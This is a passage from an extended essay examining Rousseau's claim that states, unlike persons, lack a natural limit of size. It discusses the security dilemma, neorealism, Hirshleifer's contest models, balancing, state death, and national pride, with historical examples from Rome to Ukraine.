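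Rome is the best-known empire that grew for centuries and then stopped. In Taagepera's table it had 2 million square kilometres in 50 BC, 3.5 million half a century later, and 4.4 million from AD 100 to AD 350. Marchetti and Ausubel think their fortnight limit applied to Rome, and point to the 90,000 kilometres of paved road that carried its messengers. But a limit set by cost is only one explanation. Parthia and the German tribes may have fought too well, or Rome may have grown strong enough to feel safe, in which case Rousseau's account of fear would explain the halt. The area figures alone cannot show which explanation is right. It does seem clear that ancient empires had no common maximum size, because Han China grew to one and a half times Rome's size in the same centuries. Rome lasted longer, and *More People, Fewer States* contrasts its tolerance of local autonomy with the harsh central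 bureaucracy of the Han.

A *federation* is a union of states that share a court and a military force but continue to exist as states. It can avoid some of the disadvantages of size that Rousseau described, because each member keeps laws that suit it while all of them share the cost of defence. The United States grew from 2.3 million square kilometres in 1790 to 9.4 million in 1867, and the new states had their own legislatures. Rousseau would have objected that a federation adds a layer of officials and leaves neighbours under different laws. The United States also did not grow simply by accepting applicants, since it bought Louisiana from France and took much of the south-west from Mexico after a war. The European Union, which Marchetti and Ausubel include among their twenty empires, is a clearer example of growth by application. Nothing in the nature of a federation sets a maximum size,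 and the disadvantages of size may limit it less tightly than they limit an empire. Its members can also agree on a limit, though they can later change their minds. When Germany reunited in 1990, for example, it repealed the article of its constitution under which other parts of Germany could join. Rousseau overlooks the possibility of agreed limits when he infers from the artificiality of states that they have no limits.

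Whether states have a natural limit of size depends partly on what "size" means, since a city-state can grow rich without gaining land. In *The Social Contract* Rousseau measures a state by its territory and its population. Distance and diversity hardly restrain the growth of a trading city's wealth. Singapore has about six million people on a few hundred square kilometres and would barely show on Taagepera's maps. Rousseau's claim that a state can "always" grow is most plausible for this kind of growth, but he thought it brought little security. A people whose situation leaves it only commerce or war, he wrote, depends on its neighbours, and its existence can never be more than short and uncertain. Venice, where he had worked, had not had a short existence. It had been a trading power for centuries, though it had also acquired a good deal of land. But it was not safe either, and Napoleon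 ended its independence in 1797.

A person who commands an army seems to be a counterexample to Rousseau's fourth step, because his body has a fixed size but his power extends beyond what his body can do. Rousseau could answer that the army is already an artificial body, since on his account men become soldiers only after they become citizens. In Becker's translation of the manuscript, he also remarks that a man who commands nobody has little ambition. This answer preserves the contrast between persons and states, but only for persons without followers, since only they have a natural measure. Rousseau therefore also needs his claim that people in the state of nature do not form lasting groups. Hobbes would not accept that claim, since he thinks the weakest men can band together to kill the strongest.

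A commander's power may end when he dies. Alexander the Great ruled 5.2 million square kilometres when he died in 323 BC, and his generals then divided the empire among themselves. The Mongol empire covered about 13.5 million square kilometres when Genghis Khan died in 1227, but his successors expanded it until it reached 24 million in 1309. It broke up the following year.

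## Why relative power keeps a state from feeling safe

The drawbacks of growth do not make states equal in size, so most states have a neighbour that is stronger or may become so. In his sixth, seventh and eighth steps, Rousseau argues that a state's size is relative, that its safety requires it to outgrow its neighbours, and that the resulting inequality can grow until one state has absorbed the rest. He does not explain why a stronger neighbour is dangerous. Political scientists have since offered a reason, and an economist has worked out when this inequality would grow and when it would shrink.

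### How a state grows weaker by standing still

In 1871 France lost Alsace and part of Lorraine to the new German Empire. Over the next forty years it lost no more land in Europe, and its population rose from about 36 million to nearly 40 million, but Germany's rose from about 41 million to about 65 million. France went from almost nine people for every ten Germans to six. Though it had grown, it had become weaker relative to Germany. Its governments made an alliance with Russia in the 1890s and in 1913 lengthened military service from two years to three.

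Rousseau's sixth step describes this well as far as strength in war goes, but how much the change should have worried anyone depended on how likely war was.

Rousseau criticised the abbé de Saint-Pierre's proposal for a league of European princes with a common court and army. A lasting peace would have increased everyone's trade, but Rousseau wrote in *A Lasting Peace through the Federation of Europe and The State of War* that no prince would value a benefit every state shared, because princes notice such advantages only when others lack them. Whoever wants to increase his relative power "is bound to seek only such gains as are exclusive".

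Suppose two princes each have a strength of 100. Peace would raise both to 130, while a raid would leave the winner with 110 and the loser with 90. A prince who cares only about relative power chooses the raid because it puts him ahead of his rival, even though he ends up 20 weaker than he would have been under peace.

The reasoning changes with three states. If all three start at 100, and two of them trade and grow to 130 while the third stays the same, each partner raises its share of the total from 33 to 36 per cent. Princes who want only relative power can therefore cooperate, as long as they leave somebody out. Rousseau's remark holds strictly only for gains that everyone shares, which is what Saint-Pierre was offering. It also depends on princes having no other aim. Governments often sign treaties that enrich a rival, presumably because they also want their own people to be richer,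 or because they do not expect to fight.

### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term *security dilemma* for a situation in which what one state does to be safe makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose a government fears an attack and raises ten new regiments. Its neighbour can see the regiments but not the reason for them, and troops that can hold a border can usually also cross it. So the neighbour raises ten regiments too. Both have now paid for new regiments and neither is safer, and the first government may take the response as proof that it was right to be afraid.

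*The Rousseauian roots of neorealism* (Clarkson, 2025) reports that scholars generally agree on four conditions for the security dilemma: states have no common ruler, can attack one another, want to survive, and are uncertain about one another's intentions. No state has to want conquest. Greed and the love of glory would make the dilemma worse, but it can arise without them.

The fourth condition supplies the premise that Rousseau left unstated. Clarkson reports the political scientist Sebastian Rosato's reasons for thinking that governments can seldom be sure what others intend. Only a handful of people know a state's plans, the evidence about them is often ambiguous, and governments sometimes have reason to deceive. Future intentions are even harder to know because they do not exist yet, and even an honest king cannot vouch for his successor. On this account, a strong neighbour is dangerous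 even if it is friendly now, because it may change, and by then it may be too late to catch up.

Clarkson finds the same thought in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Rousseau's earliest men live almost entirely in the present and have no reason to fear people who are not attacking them. They begin to fear what others may do tomorrow only when they can think of themselves as lasting through time. Clarkson concludes that the lack of a ruler does not by itself cause a contest for safety, since those involved must also look ahead. Governments nearly always look ahead, and they have a longer future to worry about than any person does because the states they govern outlast them.

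The argument is weakest in how much certainty it assumes a government needs. In Clarkson's summary of this view, states must be nearly certain of one another's peaceful intentions before they stop competing, a standard few people apply in any other part of life. Canada cannot be nearly certain what the United States will want in fifty years, yet it does not try to match American power. Canadians may think an attack very unlikely, or they may know they could not match American power anyway. If the first explanation is right, Rousseau was wrong to write that a state feels weak as long as any other is stronger. Uncertainty gives a government reason for concern, but how much depends on how likely an attack is.

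Clarkson uses the American political scientist Robert Jervis's distinction between two models of conflict. In the *deterrence model* the other side is greedy, and concessions encourage it. In the *spiral model* the other side is afraid, and concessions calm it. Clarkson thinks that Hobbes's view of human nature points to the deterrence model and Rousseau's to the spiral model. But Rousseau did not think the rulers of his day were merely afraid. In his summary of Saint-Pierre's plan he wrote that he had taken men as they are, "unjust, grasping and setting their own interest above all things". A government that knew only Rousseau's theory would still have to find out whether its neighbour was greedy or afraid, and the security dilemma arises because this is so hard to do.

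### Neorealism and its debt to Rousseau

*Neorealism* explains states' behavior mainly by the lack of a ruler above them and how power is divided among them. Its founder, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, sorted explanations of war in *Man, the State, and War* (1959) into three kinds, based on human nature, bad states, or the system in which states live without a common ruler. He chose Rousseau as the chief representative of the third kind and concluded that Rousseau's account of the origin of war among states was, in broad outline, final.

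Waltz's best-known illustration is the stag hunt, from a few lines in the *Discourse on Inequality*. Some men agree to hunt a stag, which they can catch only if each keeps to his post. When a hare runs past one of them, he chases and catches it, and does not much care that his companions have lost their dinner. Waltz imagined five hungry hunters and added that even a hunter who sees that everyone would do better with the stag may take the hare, because he cannot be sure that the others will let the next hare go.

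A little distrust is enough to break up the hunt. In an invented example, a share of the stag is worth three days' food and a hare is worth one, and a hunter who waits for the stag gets nothing if any companion leaves. He does best to stay if the chance that all his companions stay is more than one in three. If he thinks each of the other four is 75 per cent likely to stay, the chance that all four do is only about 32 per cent, so he goes after the hare, even though nobody in the group is hostile and everyone is fairly reliable.

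Michael Williams, another scholar of world politics, objected that the hunt comes at an immature stage of human development in Rousseau's story and is a poor basis for a theory of states. Clarkson answers that things steadily worsen in Rousseau's story, and that Waltz meant the hunt as one example of a tendency found throughout Rousseau's work. This supports Waltz's general reading of Rousseau better than his use of the hunt. Rousseau's hunter leaves because he has almost no foresight. He has not calculated what the others will do, so the distrust is Waltz's addition.

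The stag hunt also differs from the seventh step of Rousseau's argument about states. A hunter wants to eat, and his share of the stag feeds him just as well if his companions eat too. If he could trust them, he would have no reason to leave. A prince who seeks only exclusive gains would see little point in a stag that everyone shared, even if he trusted the others. The stag hunt therefore illustrates the security dilemma, in which better information would help. In the manuscript on war, Rousseau describes a harsher conflict, where each state's safety requires the others to be weaker.

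John Mearsheimer, probably the most prominent neorealist since Waltz, comes closer to this in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argues that great powers recognise that the stronger they are relative to their rivals, the more likely they are to survive. The safest position is that of a *hegemon*, a state that dominates all those around it. Great powers that want only to survive therefore try to dominate one another, and he calls this tragic because nobody designed it. Clarkson compares these sentences with Rousseau's on the state that must outgrow its neighbours, and they match closely. However, Mearsheimer makes the claim only for great powers. Rousseau made it for states in general, which is harder to defend because some small states, such as Luxembourg, have never tried to outgrow their larger neighbours.

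Most scholars have traced neorealism to Hobbes, and Mearsheimer names Hobbes as the key predecessor, but Clarkson argues that the theory owes more to Rousseau. Rousseau wrote that if hatred of others were part of human nature, it would break through every social bond, and a man would grieve at the birth of his own children. Since people are violent in some conditions and peaceful in others, something in the conditions must explain the difference. Waltz made the same objection to Hobbes in 1990. Clarkson thinks neorealists, like Rousseau but unlike Hobbes, combine mild human motives with a dangerous situation.

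Clarkson is convincing about Waltz, who said what he had learned from Rousseau, but less convincing about Hobbes. The modest men of *Leviathan* must enlarge their power because they cannot tell which neighbours will attack, so they already face most of the security dilemma. Hobbes does need a few men who love conquest to start the trouble, but a neorealist who thinks that states must guard against the possibility of such neighbours holds a similar view.

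The reading of Rousseau is also incomplete. Hoffmann finds three causes of war in Rousseau's writings: the clash of independent states, the corruption of existing states, and the bad inclinations that people acquire in society. Hoffmann thought Rousseau sought a remedy in better states. Waltz rejected this in his *Theory of International Politics* (1979), and Clarkson supports Waltz by citing Rousseau's remark that even a well-governed republic may wage an unjust war. That remark shows that good government is not enough to prevent war, but bad government could still be one of the causes.

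Rousseau and Waltz also differ on a larger point, which Clarkson does not dwell on. Waltz held that whatever lives without a ruler must put its safety first, "be they people, corporations, states, or whatever". In the manuscript, Rousseau holds that this is true of states but not of people in their natural condition, because people have a natural limit to their size. Neorealists kept his account of fear but dropped this contrast between people and states. Whether the contrast matters depends on what happens to a state's lead over others once it has gained one.

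### When an advantage compounds

In a simplified example, two states divide a fixed output between them. The ratio of their shares equals the ratio of their forces raised to a power, *m*. Each state's forces in the next round are proportional to the share it won. If *m* is 2, a small advantage in force wins a much larger advantage in output, but if *m* is 0.5, even a large advantage in force wins only a small one in output. The first state starts with forces of 60 and the second with 40, a ratio of 1.5. The table gives the ratio in each round, with the first state's share in brackets.

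| | *m* = 2 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 (60%) | 1.5 (60%) | 1.5 (60%) |
| Round 1 | 2.25 (69%) | 1.5 (60%) | 1.22 (55%) |
| Round 2 | 5.1 (84%) | 1.5 (60%) | 1.11 (53%) |
| Round 3 | 25.6 (96%) | 1.5 (60%) | 1.05 (51%) |

Neither state has a natural size limit in any column. When *m* is 2, the first state has almost everything after three rounds, which is the absorption Rousseau described. When *m* is 0.5, the two states approach equality. The lack of a limit leads to absorption only when a lead produces a larger lead. The example supports Rousseau's claim that inequality can grow this far, but he gave no reason to think it usually will.

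The example also shows how the natural measure limits a person's power. A strong man may take his neighbour's harvest, but he can eat only so much of it, and his forces do not grow with his share, so his lead cannot compound, however decisive the fight. A state's lead can compound because it can turn a conquered province into taxes and recruits. Neorealists left out this part of Rousseau's contrast, which explains why fear might lead to endless growth among states but not among people living separately.

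However, states do not gain strength in proportion to what they conquer. A state ten times as populous as its neighbour may be only five times as strong, and 5 is roughly 10 to the power 0.7. If strength always grew with size at that rate, *m* would have to be above about 1.4 for an advantage to compound, because 0.7 multiplied by 1.4 is about 1. Rousseau's remark that small states have more vigour than large ones therefore affects his eighth step, because the more vigour a state loses as it grows, the more decisive war must be to leave only one state.

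In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the American economist Jack Hirshleifer found that anarchy in contests of this kind can last only if two conditions hold. First, returns to fighting effort must diminish strongly, which means that *m*, his "decisiveness parameter", must be low enough (below 1 in the example above). Second, incomes must exceed the minimum the contenders need to survive.

His second condition matters even when the first holds. Suppose one state spends a fifth of its share on its forces and the other a tenth. With *m* at 0.5, the division settles at 2 to 1, and the less armed state survives on a third of the output. With *m* at 0.8, it settles at 16 to 1. This division is also stable, but it leaves the less armed state only about 6 per cent of the output, and if its people need 10 per cent to live, the state dies. A peaceful state can survive beside a militarised one if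 fighting is not very decisive. As *m* approaches 1, the share of a state that arms less than its neighbour shrinks towards zero.

Hirshleifer thought the same analysis covered struggles between states, gang warfare in Chicago under Prohibition, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting on a beach. Rousseau would have wanted to separate these cases, because a gang that takes over a street can hire more men with the proceeds, as a state can with a province, while a seal that wins a beach doesn't get any bigger.

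### Defence, supremacy and alliances

The example treats all force alike, whether it attacks or defends. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis asked how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If the answer is less than a dollar, both can be safe at once. Suppose one unit of defence stops three of attack, and the rivals have forces of 100 and 60 units. The weaker state needs about 33 of its 60 units to stop everything the stronger could send, and the stronger needs only 20 of its 100. Neither needs superior force to be safe, so the seventh step fails.

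Jervis also asked whether a government can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. A fortress cannot move, so a neighbour has little reason to fear it, but a tank division can attack or defend. Jervis thought the security dilemma nearly disappears where defence is easier than attack and governments can tell the two kinds of arms apart. In the example above, this corresponds to a low *m*. On the Western Front between 1915 and 1917, large advantages in men and shells gained a few kilometres.

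A defender of Rousseau can reply that nobody controls whether attack or defence has the advantage, and that governments misjudge it. In 1914 most European general staffs expected attack to win quickly and planned accordingly. A government that trusts its fortresses also has to worry that somebody will invent a way round them. This keeps some fear alive, but it does not show that superiority is the remedy, because a state that worries about new weapons can spend its money on either better defences or more provinces.

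Another objection is that the seventh step undermines itself, since a state that has outgrown all its neighbours should have nobody left to fear and should stop expanding. Rousseau gave several replies when he listed the evils of Europe's condition in his summary of Saint-Pierre's plan. The balance of power shifts constantly, so no nation can hold on to its current power. None is completely secure until it has subdued or annihilated its neighbours, and when it conquers one, another springs up in its place. A weak prince is in danger from a powerful neighbour, and a strong one from an armed alliance.

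Mearsheimer would add that no state can dominate the whole world, because armies cannot easily cross oceans against resistance. On his account, the United States dominated its own region and then worked to stop any other state from dominating Europe or Asia. That is some evidence that supremacy does not end fear. But the United States did not absorb Canada or the rest of Mexico to feel safer, although for more than a century neither could have stopped it alone. A state that is far ahead can apparently settle for staying ahead, which is much less than Rousseau's seventh step requires.

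Rousseau's remark about the armed alliance raises a third difficulty. If weaker states combine against a strong one, growth beyond some point makes a state less safe, and absorption should never happen. Scholars call such alliances *balancing*, and Waltz expected them to recur wherever states have no common ruler. Rousseau described an example. After Charles V aspired to universal empire, the Habsburgs kept Europe in alarm, and their emperor's efforts to recover that authority provoked conspiracies that nearly lost him his throne. Henry IV of France then prepared a grand league, partly out of what Rousseau called the secret hope of humbling a formidable enemy.

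An alliance is like Rousseau's stag hunt. Every member gains if all stand firm, but each may be tempted to make a separate peace. In China in the fourth and third centuries BC, the other states several times formed leagues against Qin, which broke them up by making offers to some members and attacking others. States may also combine against the weak. Prussia, Austria and Russia divided Poland in three stages from 1772, each taking a share partly so that the others would not gain alone. This largely preserved the balance among the three powers, but by 1795 Poland had disappeared as a state.

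### How often states have swallowed one another

For a long time, scholars judged whether balancing usually prevents dominance mostly from modern Europe, where would-be conquerors from the Habsburgs to Hitler failed. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight cases spanning more than two thousand years, most of them from before or outside modern Europe, and found no general tendency towards balance. States sometimes formed alliances against a rising power, but often too late or with too few members. In several of these systems one state came to dominate the rest, as Rome did around the Mediterranean and Qin did in China.

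Eight cases are too few to give a rate, and the researchers had to judge what counts as one system of states. The result still counts heavily against the idea that alliances reliably save states from absorption. It gives less support to the idea that every lead grows. Wohlforth and colleagues explain the differences between systems partly by whether a conqueror could administer what it had taken, which corresponds to how well a state turns its gains into forces. They also point to whether new states entered from outside, which resembles Rousseau's observation that another neighbour appears when one has gone.

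*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a reviewer's summary on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, reaches a similar conclusion from four books on balancing. It argues that the stronger versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence, and that the weaker version no longer derives balanced outcomes from the pressures Waltz described. It adds that rival theories, which expect one state to lead, also treat relative power as crucial. Rousseau's sixth step does not depend on whether balancing works, and the failure of balancing makes the fear behind his seventh step more reasonable.

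In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. She found that about a third of the roughly two hundred states that had existed since 1816 had died, most of them by force. States between two rivals were especially at risk. A rival may want such a buffer state to survive, but it cannot be sure that the other rival will leave it alone, so it may seize the territory first. The security dilemma between the rivals thus harms a third state, which suggests that a state's location can matter more to its survival than how greedy its neighbours are.

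Since 1945 state deaths have become rare, and conquest has ended hardly any state for good. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months. The number of states has roughly tripled, and many of the new ones are small and poorly armed. There has still been no world government, so the lack of one cannot by itself explain why states died so much more often before 1945. Fazal gives much of the credit for the change to a norm against conquest, which the United States supported. Nuclear weapons may also have helped, and so may the fact that a modern economy is harder to seize than farmland.

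This change also weakens an argument that Waltz drew from Rousseau. Clarkson attributes to both thinkers the idea that competition eliminates states that do not put their survival first, so the remaining states resemble one another. But if a state can now neglect its army for decades and survive, competition no longer selects strongly for fearful states. Governments may still act as if it did, out of habit or because their generals learned from older wars.

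A defender of Rousseau can answer that eighty years is short compared with the five thousand that Taagepera's tables cover, and that a norm lasts only while strong states uphold it. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In 2022 it launched an invasion that seemed at first to aim at control of all of Ukraine, then claimed four more provinces. Ukraine survived with a great deal of foreign help. A small state beside a large one has had more reason for fear since 2022 than it had in 1995, though its neighbour is still far less likely to annex it than in 1900.

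## Whether states want more without limit

Fear and greed can both make a government expand. A promise of safety can calm a frightened government, but stopping a greedy one takes superior force or different rulers. In his summary of Saint-Pierre's plan for a European league, Rousseau listed six motives for war. Princes fight to conquer, to protect themselves, to weaken a neighbour who has grown too strong, to defend their rights, to settle a dispute that talks could not settle, or to honour a treaty. He argued that the league would remove all six, though in different ways. A prince under the protection of all Europe would no longer fear his neighbour, and so would have no reason to weaken him. A prince who wanted to conquer would want it as much as before, and would hold back only because the league's army could beat him.

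Rousseau thought fear motivated many wars that seem to come from greed. He wrote that as long as nobody can be sure of avoiding war, each prince is anxious to begin it when it suits him, and that many attacks are unjust precautions to protect what the attacker already has. But he also described rulers who could never have enough, and he believed a state needs livelier passions than a person does.

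### Hobbes on the desire for power

Rousseau's natural man wants little beyond food and rest, but a state cannot rest. In the manuscript on war, Rousseau writes that a state without movement would be a dead body, and that the best-constituted societies are also the most active. He complains that earlier writers reversed the two, describing natural man as a madman always ready to torment others, and the body politic as if it had no passions and obeyed reason alone.

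Hobbes held that human wants have no natural end. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* he describes happiness as a continual progress from one desire to the next, and says someone whose desires had ended could no more live than someone whose senses had stopped. He says all mankind has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death".

Hobbes explains people's restless desire for power mainly by their need for security, not by greed. People do not always hope for keener pleasures, he writes, and some could be content with moderate power. They seek more because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping the means to live well that they already have. Kings, who have the most power, therefore work to secure it by laws at home and wars abroad. Once they have secured it, some want fame from further conquests, while others want ease and pleasure, or admiration for their skill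 in some art. On Hobbes's account, desire never stops, but a king who feels secure may start to want something other than land.

Rousseau answered that society had already formed the people Hobbes was describing. In Becker's translation of the manuscript, he writes that Hobbes mistook the people in front of him for natural man, and so moved a creature that could exist only in one system into another. He adds in a note that such philosophers know very well what a townsman of London or Paris is, but will never know what a man is. He grants that everyone wants to be well off, but argues that by nature a person is well off once his bodily needs are met.

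This answer works better against the love of glory than against the search for security, because seeking security requires only that people look ahead. It also weakens Rousseau's own comparison between states and individuals. The people who found and govern states are the townsmen of London and Paris, and he thought them insatiable. In a note to the *Discourse on Inequality*, he describes a civilised man who wants necessities, then luxuries, then great wealth, then subjects and slaves, and who would end, if he could, by cutting every throat until he was sole master of the universe. If people in society are like this, a state that always wants more is no worse than they are, and is worse only than natural man, whom nobody has observed.

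A more modest contrast between people and states still holds, because even a person with unlimited wants can use and enjoy only so much. Rousseau imagines a victor who has killed everyone else and owns the whole earth. The victor could not eat all its fruits himself, and nobody would be left to bring him the produce of distant countries or admire his power. Rousseau concludes that the victor would do better to enslave the others. Rousseau says this would end the state of war, since the aim is no longer to destroy, though the slaves might think they were still at war.

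The example shows that a person with unlimited wants can do little to satisfy them alone. He needs others to work, fight and keep watch for him, and a state supplies them. The state, as an artificial body, may not create unlimited wants, but it lets someone who already has them act far beyond the limits of his own body.

### What kings and ministers want

In his *Judgment* on Saint-Pierre's plan, Rousseau attributed the desire for a state's growth to its rulers. Kings, and those to whom they pass on their duties, have only two aims, he wrote, to extend their rule beyond their frontiers and to make it more absolute within them. Rousseau explained these aims by a love of command, whereas Hobbes, who had named almost the same two activities, thought kings were securing what they had.

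Conquest abroad and absolute power at home help each other. A king who rules a people of slaves can take their money and sons to conquer other peoples, and the war then gives him a pretext for new taxes and for a standing army that keeps his own subjects afraid. Rousseau writes that such a prince wants to command in order to get rich and to get rich in order to command, and will give up one for a time to get the other when he lacks it. His subjects gain nothing from his victories. Rousseau recalls Hannibal's message to Carthage that he had beaten the Romans and needed troops, and that he had made Italy pay and needed money.

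According to Rousseau, ministers need war to make themselves indispensable, find posts for their followers, profit from contracts and monopolies, and get the king away from court when their rivals are plotting there. They would ruin the state rather than lose their positions. A war that gained no land would serve these purposes nearly as well as a conquest, so ministers' motives explain frequent wars better than they explain endless growth.

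Rousseau did not think conquest made kings stronger. A prince who loses as many old subjects as he gains new ones has more land to defend and no more soldiers. Rousseau argued that the dead are the smaller part of the loss, which also includes the children not born, the extra taxes, the interrupted trade and the untended fields. He blamed such wars partly on folly, comparing sovereigns to a pilot who would rather sail among rocks in a storm to show off his skill than lie safely at anchor.

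But a king need not be foolish to start a war that harms his country, because others bear most of the cost. Rousseau remarks that a king who takes up arms seldom risks anything except his subjects' lives. For example, if a war costs a country 100 units and brings in 60 in new revenue, the country loses 40. If the king keeps half of the revenue and bears a tenth of the cost, he receives 30 and pays 10. On those terms he would profit from any conquest that brought in more than a fifth of what it cost. In an essay on another of Saint-Pierre's schemes, Rousseau makes the converse point that princes who thought of government as a duty would be as eager to shrink their states as they now are to extend them.

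This explanation depends on who decides and who bears the burden, not on the artificial character of the state. It suggests that a people governing itself would have less reason to expand, and Rousseau seems to have hoped so. The writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier reported a conversation of about 1775 in which Rousseau said that subjects might one day tire of shedding their blood for their rulers' amusement. Mercier asked whether nations would still fight without their kings. Rousseau hoped they would fight much less, because nations fight only for large and real interests, while kings fight from pride. Vaughan, introducing Rousseau's essays in 1917, thought that events had contradicted this hope, and that nations could share the madness once thought peculiar to monarchs.

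### Whether a people can have amour-propre

A king's pride is a form of amour-propre, the self-regard that depends on comparison with others. In *Realist or utopian pacifist?*, Nikolakakis (2024) argues that amour-propre belongs to peoples and to every artificial body, so removing the kings would not remove it. He reasons that states develop rivalries and boastful behaviour because they share borders and depend on one another more closely than individuals do, and that they also need patriotism to hold together. He adds that Rousseau expected democracies to wage more intense wars than rulers do. That is compatible with what Rousseau told Mercier, since peoples may fight less often than rulers but more intensely.

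This goes a little too far as an account of what Rousseau thought. As with Bloch's reading, nothing in the manuscript shows that a state cares about rank for its own sake. A people can love its laws and customs passionately without wanting its neighbour's land. In his *Considerations on the Government of Poland*, written in the early 1770s, Rousseau urged the Poles to cultivate their own customs and love of country, and warned them that whoever wants to be free must not want to be a conqueror.

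The claim is plausible about peoples, however, and does not require a group mind, because citizens can take pride in their country's standing and feel a loss that does not touch them personally. After Germany took Alsace in 1871, Parisians hung mourning wreaths on the statue of Strasbourg in the Place de la Concorde until 1918. Most of them had lost no property, and by the end many had been born after the province was lost. Such pride can outlast any one person because parents and schools pass it on. Yet no French government started a war to recover Alsace in the forty-three years before 1914, which suggests that wounded pride may last for generations without outweighing the danger of a war.

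The American philosopher John Rawls, in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), denied that liberal democratic peoples suffer from the arrogance or wounded pride that Rousseau diagnosed. According to Nikolakakis, Rawls replaced amour-propre with a proper self-respect, which a people shows by seeking recognition as an equal and granting it in return. The desire for equal recognition has a limit, because all peoples can have it at once. But only one can be first, so a people that wants to be first must keep competing even when nobody threatens it. Nikolakakis doubts that democratic institutions reliably produce proper self-respect, because a people may lose sight of its common good and pursue whatever looks like its interest at the moment.

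Colonies are the evidence hardest to reconcile with Rawls's view and with Rousseau's hope about nations. The French Republic, which had deposed its last emperor in 1870, conquered Tunisia, much of Indochina, Madagascar and large parts of West Africa. None of these countries could threaten France. Fear of rivals explains some of the haste, since each European government worried that another would take the land first, but it does not explain why they wanted the land at all. Vaughan, who thought Rousseau's silence about colonies was perhaps the weakest point in his argument, wrote that distance and the lack of any right to the land inflamed desires that had no limit.

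Yet it is unclear how far French voters shared these desires. In 1885 parliament brought down the prime minister, Jules Ferry, after a military setback in Tonkin, in the north of Vietnam, but France kept Tonkin anyway. A few officers, officials and traders badly wanted colonies, while most citizens cared little either way and each paid a small part of the cost. Rousseau's account of ministers seems to fit this better than the idea of an insatiable people.

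### States that stopped expanding

If states wanted land without limit, their governments would give up land only when forced. Cases of restraint are hard to interpret because a government may stop expanding because it is satisfied or because it cannot manage more land. Nikolakakis cites a remark attributed to Napoleon that empires die of indigestion, and Rawls's reply that the true cause is voracity.

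Rousseau's example of restraint was the Roman emperor Hadrian, who he thought had increased his power by contracting his territory. When Hadrian came to the throne in AD 117, he gave up most of what his predecessor Trajan had just conquered beyond the Euphrates. Some of those lands were in revolt, so he may only have abandoned what he could not hold. But his successor, Antoninus Pius, pushed the frontier in Britain north again around 142, and Roman troops withdrew from the new line some twenty years later. The empire was the same artificial body under all three men, but its policy changed with each emperor's view of what was worth the trouble.

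Japan is better evidence that a state may stop expanding when it has little to fear. The warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi invaded Korea in 1592 and again in 1597, intending to go on to China. After he died in 1598 his armies went home, and the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for more than two and a half centuries from 1603, never invaded the mainland. The sea protected them, and China did not attack. Japan did expand nearer home, when a Japanese lord subdued the Ryukyu Islands in 1609. After American warships forced the country to open its ports in the 1850s, a new government built a modern army and took Taiwan in 1895 and Korea in 1910. Japan therefore expanded again after the danger returned, as we would expect if fear drives expansion. But the failure in Korea may also have discouraged the shoguns from invading the mainland.

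Governments have also given up land or turned down chances to take it. In 1965 the Malaysian parliament voted unanimously to expel Singapore, two years after it had joined the federation, because Malaysia's leaders feared that the city's Chinese majority would upset Malay political dominance. Richard Maass (2020) similarly argues in *The Picky Eagle* that the United States turned down many chances to expand because its leaders did not want to share the country with people they regarded as alien. In 1848 it took the thinly settled north of Mexico and left the populous centre. A democracy that annexes a province may have to give its people the vote, which a king does not. This limit on expansion came more from prejudice than from contentment, and it applies only where the newcomers would get the vote. In 1898 the United States took the Philippines as a colony without offering it statehood.

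A government that does not want more territory still has to deal with neighbours that do. Rousseau advised the Poles to begin their reforms by reducing their territory, and added that their neighbours might be planning to do this for them. In 1772, those neighbours took part of Poland in the first partition.

Britain gave up most of its empire between 1947 and the late 1960s. Debt and colonial resistance left it little choice in many places, and American protection made the loss less dangerous. Its leaders still cared about rank. In 1946 the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, insisted that Britain build its own atomic bomb. According to an official who was present, he complained of how the American secretary of state had just talked to him. He wanted a bomb with a British flag on it so that no successor would be treated that way by an ally.

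## In what respects war between states is worse

Rousseau thought that wars between states do more harm than people did to one another before there were states, whether governments fight out of fear or greed. His view rests partly on how he thought states behave and partly on what he meant by war.

### Who can be at war

In the reordered manuscript that Becker translates, Rousseau distinguishes war from fighting. People quarrel when one gains by another's loss, and they sometimes kill in anger, but he does not count this as war. War begins when a reasoning being concludes that it cannot survive unless another is destroyed, and the other, learning of this, resolves to destroy it in turn. He argues that reaching this conclusion takes calm reasoning, so the resolution lasts. He therefore defines war as a constant, considered and manifest will to destroy an enemy. Two declared enemies who leave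 each other alone are still in a *state of war*. A truce does not end it, because both sides keep accumulating arms. Only a formal peace does, since without one neither side has evidence that the other has given up.

Rousseau later defines war again, this time only for powers, as the effect of a mutual, constant and manifest disposition to destroy the enemy state, or at least to weaken it by every possible means. His first definition does not exclude private persons, so he needs other reasons to exclude them. He argues that without a government their quarrels are too brief to count as war, and that under one nobody has the right to dispose of his own life or anyone else's. Even a duel has a fixed time and place, and the parties need a new challenge before they can fight again. He allows one exception, the private wars of the Middle Ages, which he calls unique in history.

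States are not the only groups whose hostilities last. Families in Corsica and northern Albania kept up blood feuds for generations, and these feuds fit Rousseau's first definition of war well. He could reply that a clan is already a small society. That is reasonable, but then any lasting group can be at war, whether or not it is a state.

If only states can be at war, then people without states have no wars and every war is the fault of states, but it does not follow that people without states were any safer. Hobbes used "war" to mean a known readiness to fight, which individuals can have, so he and Rousseau could agree on how many people died and still disagree about whether there had been a war. Rousseau's definition also requires war to be "constant", so a war lasts longer than a brawl by definition. To find out whether states made anything worse, one has to compare harms that can be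 described without the word "war".

Rousseau's writings suggest four ways in which war between states is worse. Hostility between states lasts longer, kills more people, exposes citizens to the evils of both law and lawlessness at the same time, and ends with one state absorbing the others. He usually compares states with individuals living apart, whom nobody has observed. The available evidence is instead about small societies, such as villages and bands of foragers. Rousseau would not have accepted their members as natural men, because he thought such peoples were already far from their first condition.

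### How long the hostility lasts

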